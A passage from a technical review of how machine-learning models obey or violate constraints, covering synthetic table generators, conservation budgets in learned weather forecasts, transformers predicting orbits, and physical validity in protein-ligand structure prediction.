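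With this layer, no record violated a constraint. In 29 of the 30 combinations, generating 1,000 records took at most 0.03 seconds longer than without it. The researchers then trained other models on the artificial records and tested them on real data. Averaged over the tables with classification tasks, all five programs produced more useful records with the layer than without it on nearly every measure.

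Such a layer can guarantee only the types of constraint it can represent. The older layer handles only linear inequalities, and in 5 of 25 combinations more than half of the records still broke some rule. Stoian and Giunchiglia's newer layer also handles either-or rules, such as a minimum price that applies only to houses in certain postcodes, and it removed these violations. Discarding bad records was a poor alternative because it lowered one common score of usefulness in 17 of 20 comparisons. Where every record broke a rule, the researchers could not obtain a usable sample even in 24 hours.

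Zhao and colleagues distinguished three kinds of constraint and found that programs that do well on one may do badly on another. Exact equations were the hardest by far. On five tables with equations such as a total that equals the sum of its parts, between 98% and 100% of the generated records violated at least one. This is partly because a number that can take any value in a range has practically no chance of landing on one exact point. But on two of the five tables, the errors were too large to be explained by rounding, since the generated values agreed with the equations less well than a constant guess at the average would have done. Violations of inequalities ranged from none on one table to 78% on another. Fitting alone can evidently be enough where the real data lie well inside the admissible region.

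### Would better models be enough?

Zhao and colleagues published their study in 2026, but the four generating programs they tested date from 2016 to 2023. No one seems to have published a repeat of ROAD-R or the diabetes study with models from 2025 or 2026. A repeat would be possible with *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), a successor to ROAD-R that has logical requirements and about 200,000 labelled driving scenarios from four American cities. Giunchiglia maintains in *Can Requirements Make Machine Learning Safer?* (2026) that neural networks can still violate even simple constraints, but the paper is a summary of a talk and contains no measurements.

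The best recent evidence therefore comes from tables. In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested TabDiff, a 2025 program that generates table rows. They had a language model propose rules from the tables' documentation and checked the rules against the real records. On five of six tables, between 92% and 99.97% of TabDiff's rows met the rules. For CTGAN, a program from 2019, the range on the same five tables was 0% to 88%. The objection from better models predicts this kind of progress. At the highest rate, 3 rows in 10,000 break a rule, and many users will ignore those rows or delete them.

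On the sixth table, which describes online news articles, only about 1% of TabDiff's rows met the rules, and the other programs did no better. Exact equations are a likely cause. The study by Zhao and colleagues seems to use the same table, with one equation defining a column as the distance of another column from 0.5, and practically every generated row in that study broke an equation. On the other five tables, most of the improvement came before 2025. TabDDPM, from 2023, already averaged 97% on them, against 98% for TabDiff.

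Wang and colleagues also built a program that receives the rules as an extra input while it generates each row. It did slightly better than TabDiff on five tables and slightly worse on the news articles, where again only about 1% of rows met the rules. Giving a model the rules as input evidently does not ensure that it follows them. On one table the program reached 100.00%, but because of rounding, that could still include one violation in 20,000 rows.

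Whether more data would close the remaining gap depends on how quickly violations fall as data is added. If the violation rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data, reducing it from one in a hundred to one in a million takes 10,000 times as much data. If the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount, it takes 100 million times as much. Researchers who predict the properties of molecules disagree about whether models trained on enough examples still need built-in physical laws.

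Developers can also train a model with feedback, rewarding it for outputs that meet the requirement. This has an advantage over ordinary fitting because the developer can concentrate on the situations in which the model fails. But a reward for compliance is mathematically a penalty for violation with the sign reversed. It lowers the average number of violations in situations that occur in training, and the limits on what penalties and tests can secure also apply. The case for feedback training is strongest where a small violation rate is acceptable and cases in use resemble those in training.

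### When building the rule in does harm

Built-in rules can make a model harder to train. The best-known examples are physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by means of a penalty for breaking it. On some equations that ordinary numerical methods solve easily, they settle on a wrong solution. Take a wave that moves at a constant speed c without changing its shape. Its height u obeys

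∂u/∂t + c × ∂u/∂x = 0

A completely flat surface, u = 0, satisfies this equation everywhere, so its penalty for breaking the law is zero. Its only error is that it misses the starting wave. The true solution satisfies the equation and matches that wave, so its total loss is lower. The data and the rule therefore do not conflict, unlike in the market shares example, but the search can stay near flat solutions and never find the right one.

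A heavy penalty can also slow the search down. Suppose that training adjusts two numbers, u and v, which should be equal, and minimises

(u − a)² + (v − b)² + λ(u − v)²

The penalty makes the loss very steep when the difference between u and v changes, but not when both move together. A simple search must take small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep direction. With λ = 1,000, each step removes at most about 0.1% of the remaining error in the other direction. Increasing the weight to get closer to the rule therefore slows the fit to the data. This may be one reason none of the best accuracy scores in ROAD-R came from the largest weight, although the researchers did not examine the cause.

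Hard constraints remove the need to choose a weight, but they can obstruct training in another way. If a layer replaces a proposed 15 with 14, it also replaces a slightly better proposal of 14.9 with 14, so the improvement gives the model no training signal. This did little damage in the experiments with tables, where Stoian and colleagues found that programs trained with the layer almost always produced better records than programs that received it only after training. The training failures are therefore a good argument against some penalties but a weaker one against built-in rules in general.

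Another objection is that a mechanism enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. One of the rules in the house-price data used by Stoian and Giunchiglia is that any house in two particular postcodes costs more than 400,000 dollars. That may be true of the recorded sales, but it isn't true by definition, so a cheaper sale is possible. A generator with this rule built in can never produce one, even if many cheaper houses later come onto the market, whereas an ordinary model fitted to the new sales would adapt.

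Letting a language model find the rules does not remove the danger. Zhao and colleagues caution that their check against the real table shows only that a rule agrees with the data, not that it is correct, and that discovered rules may carry over historical bias. The model may also miss rules. Asked once for rules about categories, each of two recent language models proposed rules that caught 44% of the violations in a test. Repeated checking and revision raised this to at least 96%, but for inequalities the figure was still only 83% with one of the models.

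Built-in rules can be wrong, but a model without them may still learn a wrong rule from the data, such as a pattern about postcodes, in a form that nobody can read. People can inspect a written rule and correct any mistake they find. Designers should therefore enforce only what people have good grounds to call a requirement, which excludes most patterns that merely hold in the records.

### Which premises hold for which classes

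For consistency by logic or definition, the premise about averages holds wherever outputs are continuous or must satisfy exact equations. The premise about records is weak here, because the data obey the rule apart from recording errors, and the rule rarely changes. Better models should therefore violate loose inequalities less often, as the newer table generators do. Enforcement is still easy to justify, because a check takes almost no computation and the constrained versions have mostly been at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones.

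The world never breaks natural laws either. Accumulating errors are a greater concern here, because a forecasting model often takes its own output as the next input, so a small loss of mass can grow from step to step. The objection about training also applies most directly to natural laws, because they are usually differential equations.

The shortcomings of testing matter most for operating and safety limits. Operators avoid dangerous states, so the records contain few of them, yet a single breach can destroy equipment or kill someone. How much these shortcomings matter depends on the damage a breach would do, and occasional small breaches may be acceptable if the limit has a generous margin.

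Fitting recorded driving does not ensure that a model obeys conduct law, such as traffic rules. Drivers break these rules, recordings contain few of the most dangerous encounters, and legislatures change the rules. Even a perfect fit would not bring perfect compliance, because a model that imitated human drivers perfectly would also speed.

The first premise applies to only some laws on decisions about individuals. Some of these laws concern rates across a group. Such a requirement is itself an average, so developers can train for it directly and estimate compliance from a sample of moderate size. Other laws protect each person separately, for instance by requiring a reason for a refusal, and a good average does not excuse a violation. Where past decisions were discriminatory, the premise about records is strong for both kinds of law.

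A limit on what a model may produce, such as a ban on certain images, covers every output, so the arguments about averages and rare violations also apply to it. A duty to erase someone's data needs a different argument. Fitting the data more closely can even make that duty harder to meet if the model retains more of the person's record.

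## Natural laws in forecasts of weather and motion

Most learned weather models forecast six hours ahead, then use that forecast as the starting point for the next six. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, and small violations of a natural law can build up along the way.

### The budgets

For the atmosphere as a whole, three budgets must balance over every step:

dry air after = dry air before

water after − water before = evaporation − rain and snow

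energy after − energy before = energy entering − energy leaving

The mass of dry air, meaning everything in the air except water, stays the same over the length of a weather forecast. *The Alpha–Omega Problem in the Assessments of Atmospheric Power* (2026) explains that the total mass of the atmosphere changes because water evaporates into it and rains out. If 1,000 units of air contain 3 units of water and 0.1 units rain out, the total should fall to 999.9. A model that keeps the total at 1,000 wrongly adds 0.1 units of dry air.

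Forecasters also expect rainfall never to be negative. This is the easiest of these requirements to check, but it follows from the definition of rainfall, so it belongs under logic and definition rather than natural laws.

A small imbalance matters little in a short forecast but can add up in a long one. If a model loses 0.001% of its dry air at each six-hour step, it has lost 0.04% after ten days, which lowers the average air pressure at the ground by about 0.4 hectopascals (hPa) out of roughly 1,000. After a year the loss is 1.4%, or some 14 hPa, comparable to the pressure drop in a moderate low-pressure system but spread over the whole Earth. After ten years the model has lost nearly 14% of its atmosphere. These figures assume that the error always has the same sign. If each step instead gains or loses 0.001% at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical error after a year's 1,460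 steps is only about 0.04% (0.001% × √1460).

### Negative rain in AIFS

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system, the IFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of AIFS in use before February 2025 often produced negative rainfall. That version also forecast total rain and convective rain (the part from showers and thunderstorms) separately, and its convective rain frequently exceeded its total.

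The Centre used to set negative values to zero after the model had finished. That removed the impossible numbers but left another fault, which was that the model forecast light rain far too often. The 2025 update moves the correction into the last layer of the model, so that the model trains with it. The layer applies three kinds of bound:

- Rain, runoff, water vapour and sunlight at the ground cannot fall below zero.
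- Total cloud cover and soil moisture stay between 0 and 1.
- The model forecasts convective rain and snowfall as shares of total precipitation, and low, medium and high cloud as shares of total cloud. Each share stays between 0 and 1.

If the model predicts 8 mm of rain and a convective share of 1.3, the layer reduces the share to 1, so all 8 mm are forecast as convective rain.

The new version produces no negative rain. Measured against weather stations, its rain forecasts gained about a day of skill over both the old version and the IFS, so a four-day forecast is now about as good as a three-day forecast used to be. Because the update also included more training data and a new training schedule, Moldovan and colleagues retrained the new model without the bound on rain and compared forecasts with and without the bound for the summer of 2023. Without it, the rain forecasts were about as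 good as the old version's, so the bound accounts for most of the gain in rain. The improvements of 4–6% in other forecasts came mainly from the data and the training schedule.

Forbidding negative rainfall improves a forecast because the model no longer has to output exactly zero wherever it stays dry, which is hard for a formula with continuous outputs. Instead, the last layer turns any negative number into zero. When Moldovan and colleagues removed this layer from the trained model, they found strongly negative values over the Sahara that rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain. The negative values had apparently come to indicate how unlikely rain was. The drawback, as with the artificial tables, is that values the layer replaces give no training signal.

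The bounds leave several problems unsolved. AIFS still forecasts too little rain above 10 mm a day, probably because it smooths its forecasts. It could in principle report 80% total cloud cover but no cloud at any of the three heights, since each share may be zero. Moldovan and colleagues did not address the conservation of mass and energy.

### How far forecasts drift

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, provide a set of tests for exactly these budgets. They took archived forecasts for 2020, one ten-day forecast starting on each day of the year. The air pressure at the ground gives the mass of air above it, so they could calculate the world's dry air as

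M = Σ area × (surface pressure / g − water vapour)

where the sum runs over all grid cells, g is the acceleration due to gravity and the water vapour is the mass above each square metre. They then fitted a straight line to M over the ten days and expressed its slope as a percentage of the starting mass per day. Water and energy really do vary, so for these they subtracted the trend in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the Centre produces and on which most learned weather models train.

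The table gives the drift over ten days, in per cent per day. HRES is the Centre's physics-based forecast. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast are purely learned, while NeuralGCM combines learned parts with a conventional solver for the equations of air motion.

| Model | Dry air | Water | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.1014 | −0.0101 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.2703 | −0.0175 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.1849 | −0.0023 |
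| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.0183 | +0.0029 |

GraphCast loses about 0.03% of its dry air in ten days, too little to notice in a weather forecast. The drift in water is larger. Over the same period, Pangu-Weather dries the atmosphere by 2.7% relative to ERA5, and GraphCast moistens it by 1.8%.

Kasteleyn and colleagues conclude that hybrid models such as NeuralGCM hold the budgets better than purely learned ones, but the figures support this less clearly than they first appear to. The archive has no surface pressure for NeuralGCM, so the calculation uses ERA5's, and NeuralGCM's dry-air result therefore mostly reflects ERA5. HRES, which solves the physical equations, drifts more in energy than GraphCast does. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute HRES's losses to its builders wanting accurate forecasts for the coming days, not a closed budget over years. The archive also lacks rain and evaporation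 data for some models, so the test can compare trends in total water but cannot check the water budget. The models are also fairly old, with Pangu-Weather and GraphCast both dating from 2022.

The conservation tests excluded FuXi, a learned model from 2023, because the archive has no humidity data for it, but FuXi did badly on a test of its winds. Away from the equator, winds high above the ground blow at roughly the speed set by pressure differences and the Earth's rotation. FuXi's winds departed from that relation by 4.9 metres per second more than ERA5's did after 12 hours, and by 28.8 more after ten days. For GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, the difference from ERA5 stayed within about 2 metres per second.

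This relation between wind and pressure is only an approximation, as is the balance between gravity and the upward decrease in pressure, and real storms depart from both. The learned models followed the second relation more closely than ERA5 did, which Kasteleyn and colleagues count as a fault because it suggests that the models had smoothed away real disturbances. Forcing either relation to hold exactly would make the forecasts less realistic, so only the exact budgets are suitable as hard constraints.

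### Correcting the budgets at every step

A model can also repair its budgets as it goes along. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, added a correction layer to FuXi and trained it with and without the layer on a coarser grid. After each six-hour step the layer makes four changes, in this order:

1. It sets negative humidity and rain to zero.
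2. It multiplies the water in the lower atmosphere by a single factor, chosen so that the mass of dry air returns to its starting value.
3. It multiplies rain everywhere by a factor that closes the water budget.
4. It multiplies temperature everywhere by a factor that closes the energy budget.

The third change scales the forecast rain so that water is conserved. If 100 units of water evaporate and the air's water content rises by 1 unit, 99 units must have fallen as rain. If the model forecasts 104 units, the layer multiplies the rain in every grid cell by 99/104, or about 0.95, which leaves dry cells dry. This correction must follow the previous step because it uses the corrected water content from that step.

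The second change conserves dry air by adjusting water. This works because Sha and colleagues add up the air between two fixed pressures, 1,000 and 1 hPa, which fixes the total mass in the calculation. Any dry air that is lost therefore appears as extra water, and scaling the water restores it. For the same reason, the correction keeps the total water almost constant, although it varies somewhat in the real atmosphere, so the layer enforces a simplified version of the law.

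The layer reduced the error in dry air by 80–95%, and the remaining error comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. It reduced errors in the water budget by a factor of at least 100,000 and errors in the energy budget by a factor of about 10 million.

Rain forecasts improved most. One and two days ahead, FuXi without the layer was about 20% worse than HRES. With the layer, it was only slightly worse for the first three days and 5–7% better after that. For temperature, pressure and wind, the layer typically helped from the fourth day, and the benefit grew with forecast length. Both results use ERA5 as the truth, which favours models trained on it over HRES but favours both versions of FuXi equally.

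The budgets may not have caused the improvement in rain forecasts. The layer also sets negative rain to zero, and in AIFS a similar bound produced most of the improvement without any budget. Sha and colleagues attribute the improvement to less false drizzle in dry regions such as the Sahara. Multiplying drizzle by 0.95 hardly reduces it, so the model must have learned to avoid drizzle by training with the layer. Either the bound or the water budget could have led to this. Training a version with only the bound would show whether the budgets contributed.

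In *WIND*, Aich, Fürst and colleagues (2026) tested a constraint on the mass of dry air by itself. Their model starts each forecast from random noise and removes the noise in stages. At each stage they nudged the emerging forecast towards the correct mass of dry air, which required no retraining. Over 14 days this made the forecasts neither better nor worse overall, and rain forecasts didn't improve. In a four-year run, the mass of dry air stayed at the target throughout with the nudging, but began to drift after about 200 days without it.

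There is therefore little practical reason to conserve the mass of dry air in a ten-day forecast, but doing so may determine whether a simulation of several years is usable. Closing the water and energy budgets may help even within ten days. Global conservation does not ensure that the air is in the right place, because a model can lose air over Europe and gain the same amount over the Pacific. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not enforce conservation within each region.

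### A training record that breaks the law

ERA5 comes from a physics-based model that its makers repeatedly correct with observations. If barometers across a region read higher than the model predicted, the correction raises the pressure there, which adds air that did not flow in from anywhere. The resulting record is closer to the real weather at that hour, but its budgets, such as that of air mass, no longer balance exactly. The corrections also disturb the balance between gravity and pressure, which the underlying model enforces. The published fields can deviate from this balance by about 0.1 °C at a height of some 5.5 km, according to *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025).

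Sha and colleagues found errors in ERA5's dry air mass of the order of 10¹⁴ kg, or about 0.002% of the total. FuXi without the correction layer made errors of the same size because it closely fitted ERA5, its training data, which already broke the law. Earlier in this reference, Scher and colleagues advised distrusting readings that conflict with a natural law. Here that means distrusting ERA5 on dry air mass while still relying on it for nearly everything else.

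The errors in ERA5 have little effect on ERA5 itself because new observations keep correcting the total, but a forecasting model receives no new observations once it has started. The total amount of dry air in FuXi's forecast fell for the first 72 hours and then rose until day 15. FuXi was trained on forecasts of up to 72 hours, which may explain why the trend reversed at that point.

A model that obeys the law exactly must therefore differ from ERA5 somewhere, and a score that uses ERA5 as the truth will count the difference as an error. *PhysMetrics.Weather* avoids this problem for dry air, where the target is zero drift. But it measures drift in water and energy relative to ERA5, so a model with perfect budgets could score poorly whenever ERA5's budgets do not balance. The conflict seems minor over ten days, because FuXi matched ERA5 better with the correction layer than without it. It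 may be larger in long runs, because Aich and colleagues found a seasonal cycle in ERA5's dry air mass that is absent from their corrected run.

MERRA-2, an American counterpart of ERA5, treats mass differently. In its model, evaporation and rain change the atmosphere's total mass, but the mass of dry air stays constant. *The Alpha–Omega Problem in the Assessments of Atmospheric Power* points out that imbalances can still arise when the model's makers add observations and convert the output for the archive. Some of the apparent imbalance comes from the way researchers calculate it. Sha and colleagues obtained 5.18 × 10¹⁸ kg of dry air from their fixed pressure levels, about 1% above a more careful estimate that allows for mountains.

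### Orbits without gravity

Planets are a simpler case, because one short law determines their motion and a computer can simulate as many orbits as anyone wants. The force between a sun and a planet is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It received only positions and had to predict the next ones. Its predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

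They then trained the model a little further to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for the model's forces in each of five samples, and none was the law of gravitation. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not contain the distance. With a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

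Missing information about the planets' masses does not fully explain the model's failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the orbits contain almost no information about that mass, because a planet is so light that its mass hardly affects its own orbit and the simulations left out the pull between planets. In the test on our solar system, however, Vafa and colleagues scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which cancels out the planet's mass, and the model still failed. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

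The strange formulas have received more attention than they deserve. A program that searches for formulas will always return one, even for numbers that follow no simple rule. The formulas are evidence that the model's forces do not follow Newton's law, but they do not show that the model calculates cosines of cosines.

### Why the law did not emerge

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause and found three design choices that matter.

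The first is how the model receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the model has no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model and could recover the bins' positions only roughly (R² of about 0.86), so that a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity. Using fewer bins helped much more than using a larger model, but very few bins make the predictions coarse.

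Vafa and colleagues found that giving the model plain numbers instead of bins worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors, which could send a planet's predicted path into the sun or off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

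The law of gravitation still did not appear. A model given the past 100 positions seemed to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues could recover the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from the model's internal values (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). The model's approach roughly matches Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, rather than Newton's derivation of them from a force.

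The third choice was therefore the number of past positions. In Newton's mechanics, for a short time step Δt, the next position follows approximately from the last two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun. When the model's input was limited to two positions, the force became readable from the model's internal values with an R² of about 0.999, and the ellipse became harder to read.

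The reply answers a narrower question than the one Vafa and colleagues posed. In its simulations every sun has the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. In the original simulations the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten, and a model would need at least three positions to work it out. Vafa and colleagues also judged the forces that the model produced, while Liu and colleagues looked for forces in its internal values, where a quantity can be present without the model using it. Liu and colleagues make a good case that bins and long histories make it harder for a model to learn the law, but they do not prove that removing them would have been enough in the original experiment.

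Restricting the model to two positions also builds in part of the answer, because the choice comes from knowing that Newton's law has this form. A developer choosing by prediction error alone would have picked the model with 100 positions, which predicted orbits more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

### Cases unlike the training data

A model that only continues ellipses will fail when the path stops being an ellipse, for example when a heavy body passes close to the planet. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would do better in unfamiliar situations. But a law carries over to new cases only if the model includes everything the law acts on. Their own two-position model would probably fail here too, because it learned only the pull of one sun of fixed mass, and the passing body exerts its own pull.

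A model can predict orbits that obey the law and still be useless for calculating forces, just as Kepler's ellipses were, so the experiment by Vafa and colleagues does not show that the predicted orbits break the law. Anyone who needs only the orbits can test them directly by checking whether energy stays constant along the predicted path. The wrong forces are a reason for caution about using the same model for a new task.

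In weather, the unfamiliar cases are often the ones people most need to know about. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten learned models, including AIFS, GraphCast and FuXi, and found that they underestimate record-breaking extremes, with larger errors the further an event exceeded the record. Correcting the forecast's global mass or energy is unlikely to fix this. A forecast can make a heatwave five degrees too cool and still contain the right amount of air, and its total energy can also be right if the rest of the globe is slightly too warm.

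However, learned models sometimes succeed on rare events. A snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 broke records and had no clear precedent in the training data, but AIFS forecast it ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS did. Moldovan and colleagues chose this case, so it is weak evidence of how often AIFS succeeds.

A warmer climate is a harder test, because every day in it differs from the training data. Aich and colleagues took the storm that flooded parts of western Germany in July 2021 and made the starting conditions 2 °C warmer, with 14% more moisture. Theory predicts about 14% more rain at the peak. Without further intervention, the model produced only 7% more within 24 hours, as it drifted back towards the climate it was trained on. When the researchers held the global average temperature and moisture at the higher values throughout, peak rainfall rose by 13.9%. However, this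 close match is partly due to the moisture they imposed, and it comes from a single storm.

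## Natural laws in predicted molecules and materials

Learned models also predict the positions of atoms in molecules and materials, and some recent ones deliberately leave out physics that their predecessors included. The best-known application is drug discovery. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists want to know where a candidate molecule, the ligand, will bind and what shape it will take when bound. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, take the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure and output coordinates for every atom of both.

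Many earlier protein models assembled a structure from rigid pieces and rotation angles, so most bond lengths came out right automatically. Co-folding models place each atom freely in space, so they can handle almost any chemistry but can also put atoms in physically impossible positions.

### What makes a structure impossible

Two atoms that share no bond repel each other strongly when they come too close. Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, turn this into a check that uses van der Waals radii, which describe roughly how much space each atom takes up. If atoms i and j belong to different molecules or protein chains, the distance d between them must satisfy

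d ≥ 0.85 × (rᵢ + rⱼ)

A carbon atom has a radius of about 1.7 ångströms (Å), and one ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. Two unbonded carbons must stay at least 2.89 Å apart, which is 0.85 times the sum of their radii. The repulsion between them is a natural law, but the factor 0.85 is a convention that allows the mild overlaps found in experimentally determined structures.

The other checks mostly concern the ligand:

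- Bonded atoms must be neither too close together nor too far apart, and the angles between neighbouring bonds must be plausible.
- Aromatic rings, such as the six carbons of benzene, are almost flat, so a clearly bent one is wrong.
- A carbon atom with four different neighbours can hold them in two arrangements that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. The predicted arrangement must have the right handedness, or chirality.

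Handedness differs from the rest because the mirror image of a drug is usually a possible molecule. But it is not the molecule the chemist asked about, and it may fit the protein differently. This report therefore classes reversed handedness as breaking a requirement of definition, not a natural law. *Assessing interaction recovery of predicted protein-ligand poses* (Errington, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in RoseTTAFold All-Atom, an early co-folding model. Some of the model's ligands passed every physical check but differed in handedness from the input ligand.

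### How often predictors fail the checks

Researchers became aware of the problem largely through PoseBusters, a test suite that combines such checks with 308 protein-ligand structures released after 2021. It compared DiffDock, a learned program, with GOLD, a conventional program that searches for a good fit with a hand-written scoring function. DiffDock placed ligands closer to their true positions than GOLD did, but GOLD was well ahead once the ligands also had to be physically plausible.

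AlphaFold 3 did better, but for 26% of the targets in CASP15, a blind test of structure prediction, none of its five predictions was physically valid. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues tested two openly available successors, Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3, on five sets of targets. The table gives the share of targets for which at least one of five predictions was valid.

| Test set | Targets | Boltz-2 | OpenFold-3 |
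|---|---|---|---|
| CASP15 | 66 | 70% | 82% |
| CASP16 | 52 | 54% | 69% |
| PoseBusters, single protein chain | 134 | 95% | 86% |
| PoseBusters, several chains | 164 | 50% | 59% |
| Boltz test set | 541 | 61% | 68% |

AlphaFold 3's figure for CASP15, counted the same way, is 74%, so its successors are not clearly better. The rate for a single attempt can be lower than the rate in the table. Where Boltz-2 reaches 50%, for example, the share of valid structures among all its attempts would be 13% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, and 50% if all five attempts at a target always succeeded or failed together.

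Most of the failures are clashes between chains. For each target, Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues counted the violations in the attempt that had the fewest. Over the five sets, Boltz-2's structures contained 809 pairs of clashing chains and 98 other errors, none of which was a bent ring or a reversed handedness. OpenFold-3's structures contained 604 pairs of clashing chains, 76 cases of reversed handedness and no bent rings.

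This resembles the pattern in the traffic detectors, where small failure rates added up over many rules. A large complex has many pairs of atoms that could overlap, and one bad overlap makes the whole structure invalid. That would explain why Boltz-2 does much better on single chains, where only the ligand and the protein can collide.

### Repairing a structure while it forms

A co-folding model builds a structure by diffusion. It starts with atoms in random positions and typically takes 200 steps. At each step, the network estimates the finished structure from the current noisy one, and the program moves the atoms part of the way towards that estimate. During roughly the first 150 steps, the program also adds fresh noise. Developers can intervene at any step.

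**Steering** is a soft constraint. It penalizes invalid structures during generation but doesn't rule them out. Boltz-2x, a version of Boltz-2 with steering, scores the emerging structure on seven kinds of violation, including clashes and reversed handedness. It generates several candidates in parallel, gives more weight to those with low penalties and shifts their atoms to lower the penalties further. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *DriftLite* why this takes so much computation. Shifting the atoms without weighting the candidates distorts the range of structures that the model produces. Weighting can correct this, but a few candidates tend to end up with nearly all the weight, so the program needs many candidates.

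**Projection** instead looks for the nearest valid structure. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection*, define it as the structure x that

minimises ½‖x − x̂‖² subject to C(x) = 0

where x̂ is the network's proposal and C(x) collects all the violations. One complex of 7,082 atoms has about 13 million constraints, far too many to solve at once. Their program therefore repairs one constraint at a time, moving only the atoms involved, and goes through the whole list 20 times. They trained the network together with this layer, after which two diffusion steps were enough instead of 200, and prediction became about ten times faster. They describe the result as guaranteed validity, though their solver replaces the exact condition with a very heavy penalty, so the guarantee holds only up to a small numerical tolerance.

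Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. In each of the last 40 steps, their program does the following:

1. It takes the network's estimate of the finished structure and measures how far each pair of atoms in different chains falls short of the minimum distance.
2. It selects the 200 deepest overlaps and pushes each pair apart. With Boltz-2, the push removes a quarter of the overlap, and no atom moves more than 0.45 Å.
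3. It corrects the ligand by adjusting bond lengths and angles, flattening rings and restoring the right handedness.
4. It continues the diffusion towards the corrected estimate.

If two carbons are 2.49 Å apart, for example, they overlap by 0.4 Å, and the program moves each of them by 0.05 Å.

These small pushes add up, even though the network's next estimate brings back about 92% of the overlap that each push removed. Over the 40 steps, the overlap in the network's own estimates fell by 80% in the four CASP16 targets where the repair was most active, while it rose by 12% in matching runs without the repair.

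The results depend heavily on when the structures are repaired. On targets where Boltz-2 had produced at least one invalid structure, repairs during the noisy steps left only 2% of targets with a valid structure, because the fresh noise undid them. A single repair after the last step raised this to 22%. Repeated repairs after the last step raised it to 90% but lowered a standard score of agreement with experiment from 0.81 to 0.79. With repairs during the last 40 steps, every target had a valid structure and the score stayed at 0.81.

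Both models reached 100% validity on all five test sets. Boltz-2 placed 62% of the ligands in the PoseBusters complexes within 2 Å of their true position before and after the change. Differences elsewhere were within sampling error. Computing time stayed within 3.5% of the original, and memory use did not change. Steering also reached 100% validity, but took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long and ran out of memory on nine large targets.

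The 100% should be read with caution because Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues score the method on the same constraints that it enforces. Their checks leave out strain from twisted bonds, the geometry of the protein's backbone and the placement of hydrogen atoms. The method also does not guarantee validity, since a limited push may not be enough to fix a badly tangled structure. They checked for side effects with separate tools and found that bond geometry and the packing of atoms had barely changed, so the repairs do not seem to have moved the errors elsewhere.

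Removing the clashes did not improve ligand placement either. It helps later uses of the structure, such as starting a simulation, which overlapping atoms can ruin. In weather models, by contrast, a bound on rainfall improved the forecasts themselves.

### Forces must come from an energy

A predicted structure gives only fixed atomic positions. To see how a molecule moves or whether a material is stable, researchers need the force on every atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations provide accurate forces but are slow, so learned force models approximate them in far less time.

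In these calculations, the forces follow from a potential energy V that depends only on the positions of the atoms. The force on atom i is the direction and steepness of the energy's descent at its position rᵢ:

Fᵢ = −∂V/∂rᵢ

If the atoms move around and return to where they started, V has the same value as before. The forces have therefore done no net work along the closed path:

∮ F · dr = 0

Suppose a network instead predicts the force (−ky, kx) on a particle at the point (x, y). On a circle of radius r around the origin, this force always points along the path and has strength kr. Each lap of length 2πr adds 2πkr² of energy, so the particle speeds up forever. No energy function could produce this force, because any force that comes from an energy satisfies ∂Fₓ/∂y = ∂F_y/∂x, whereas here the two derivatives are −k and k.

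Developers can build in conservation of energy by having the network predict only the potential energy V and computing the forces as its negative derivative with respect to the atomic positions. Computing the derivative makes each prediction take two to three times as much computation. Several recent models, such as ORB and EquiformerV2, therefore predict the forces directly and rely on learning the law from the training data, in which all forces are derived from an energy.

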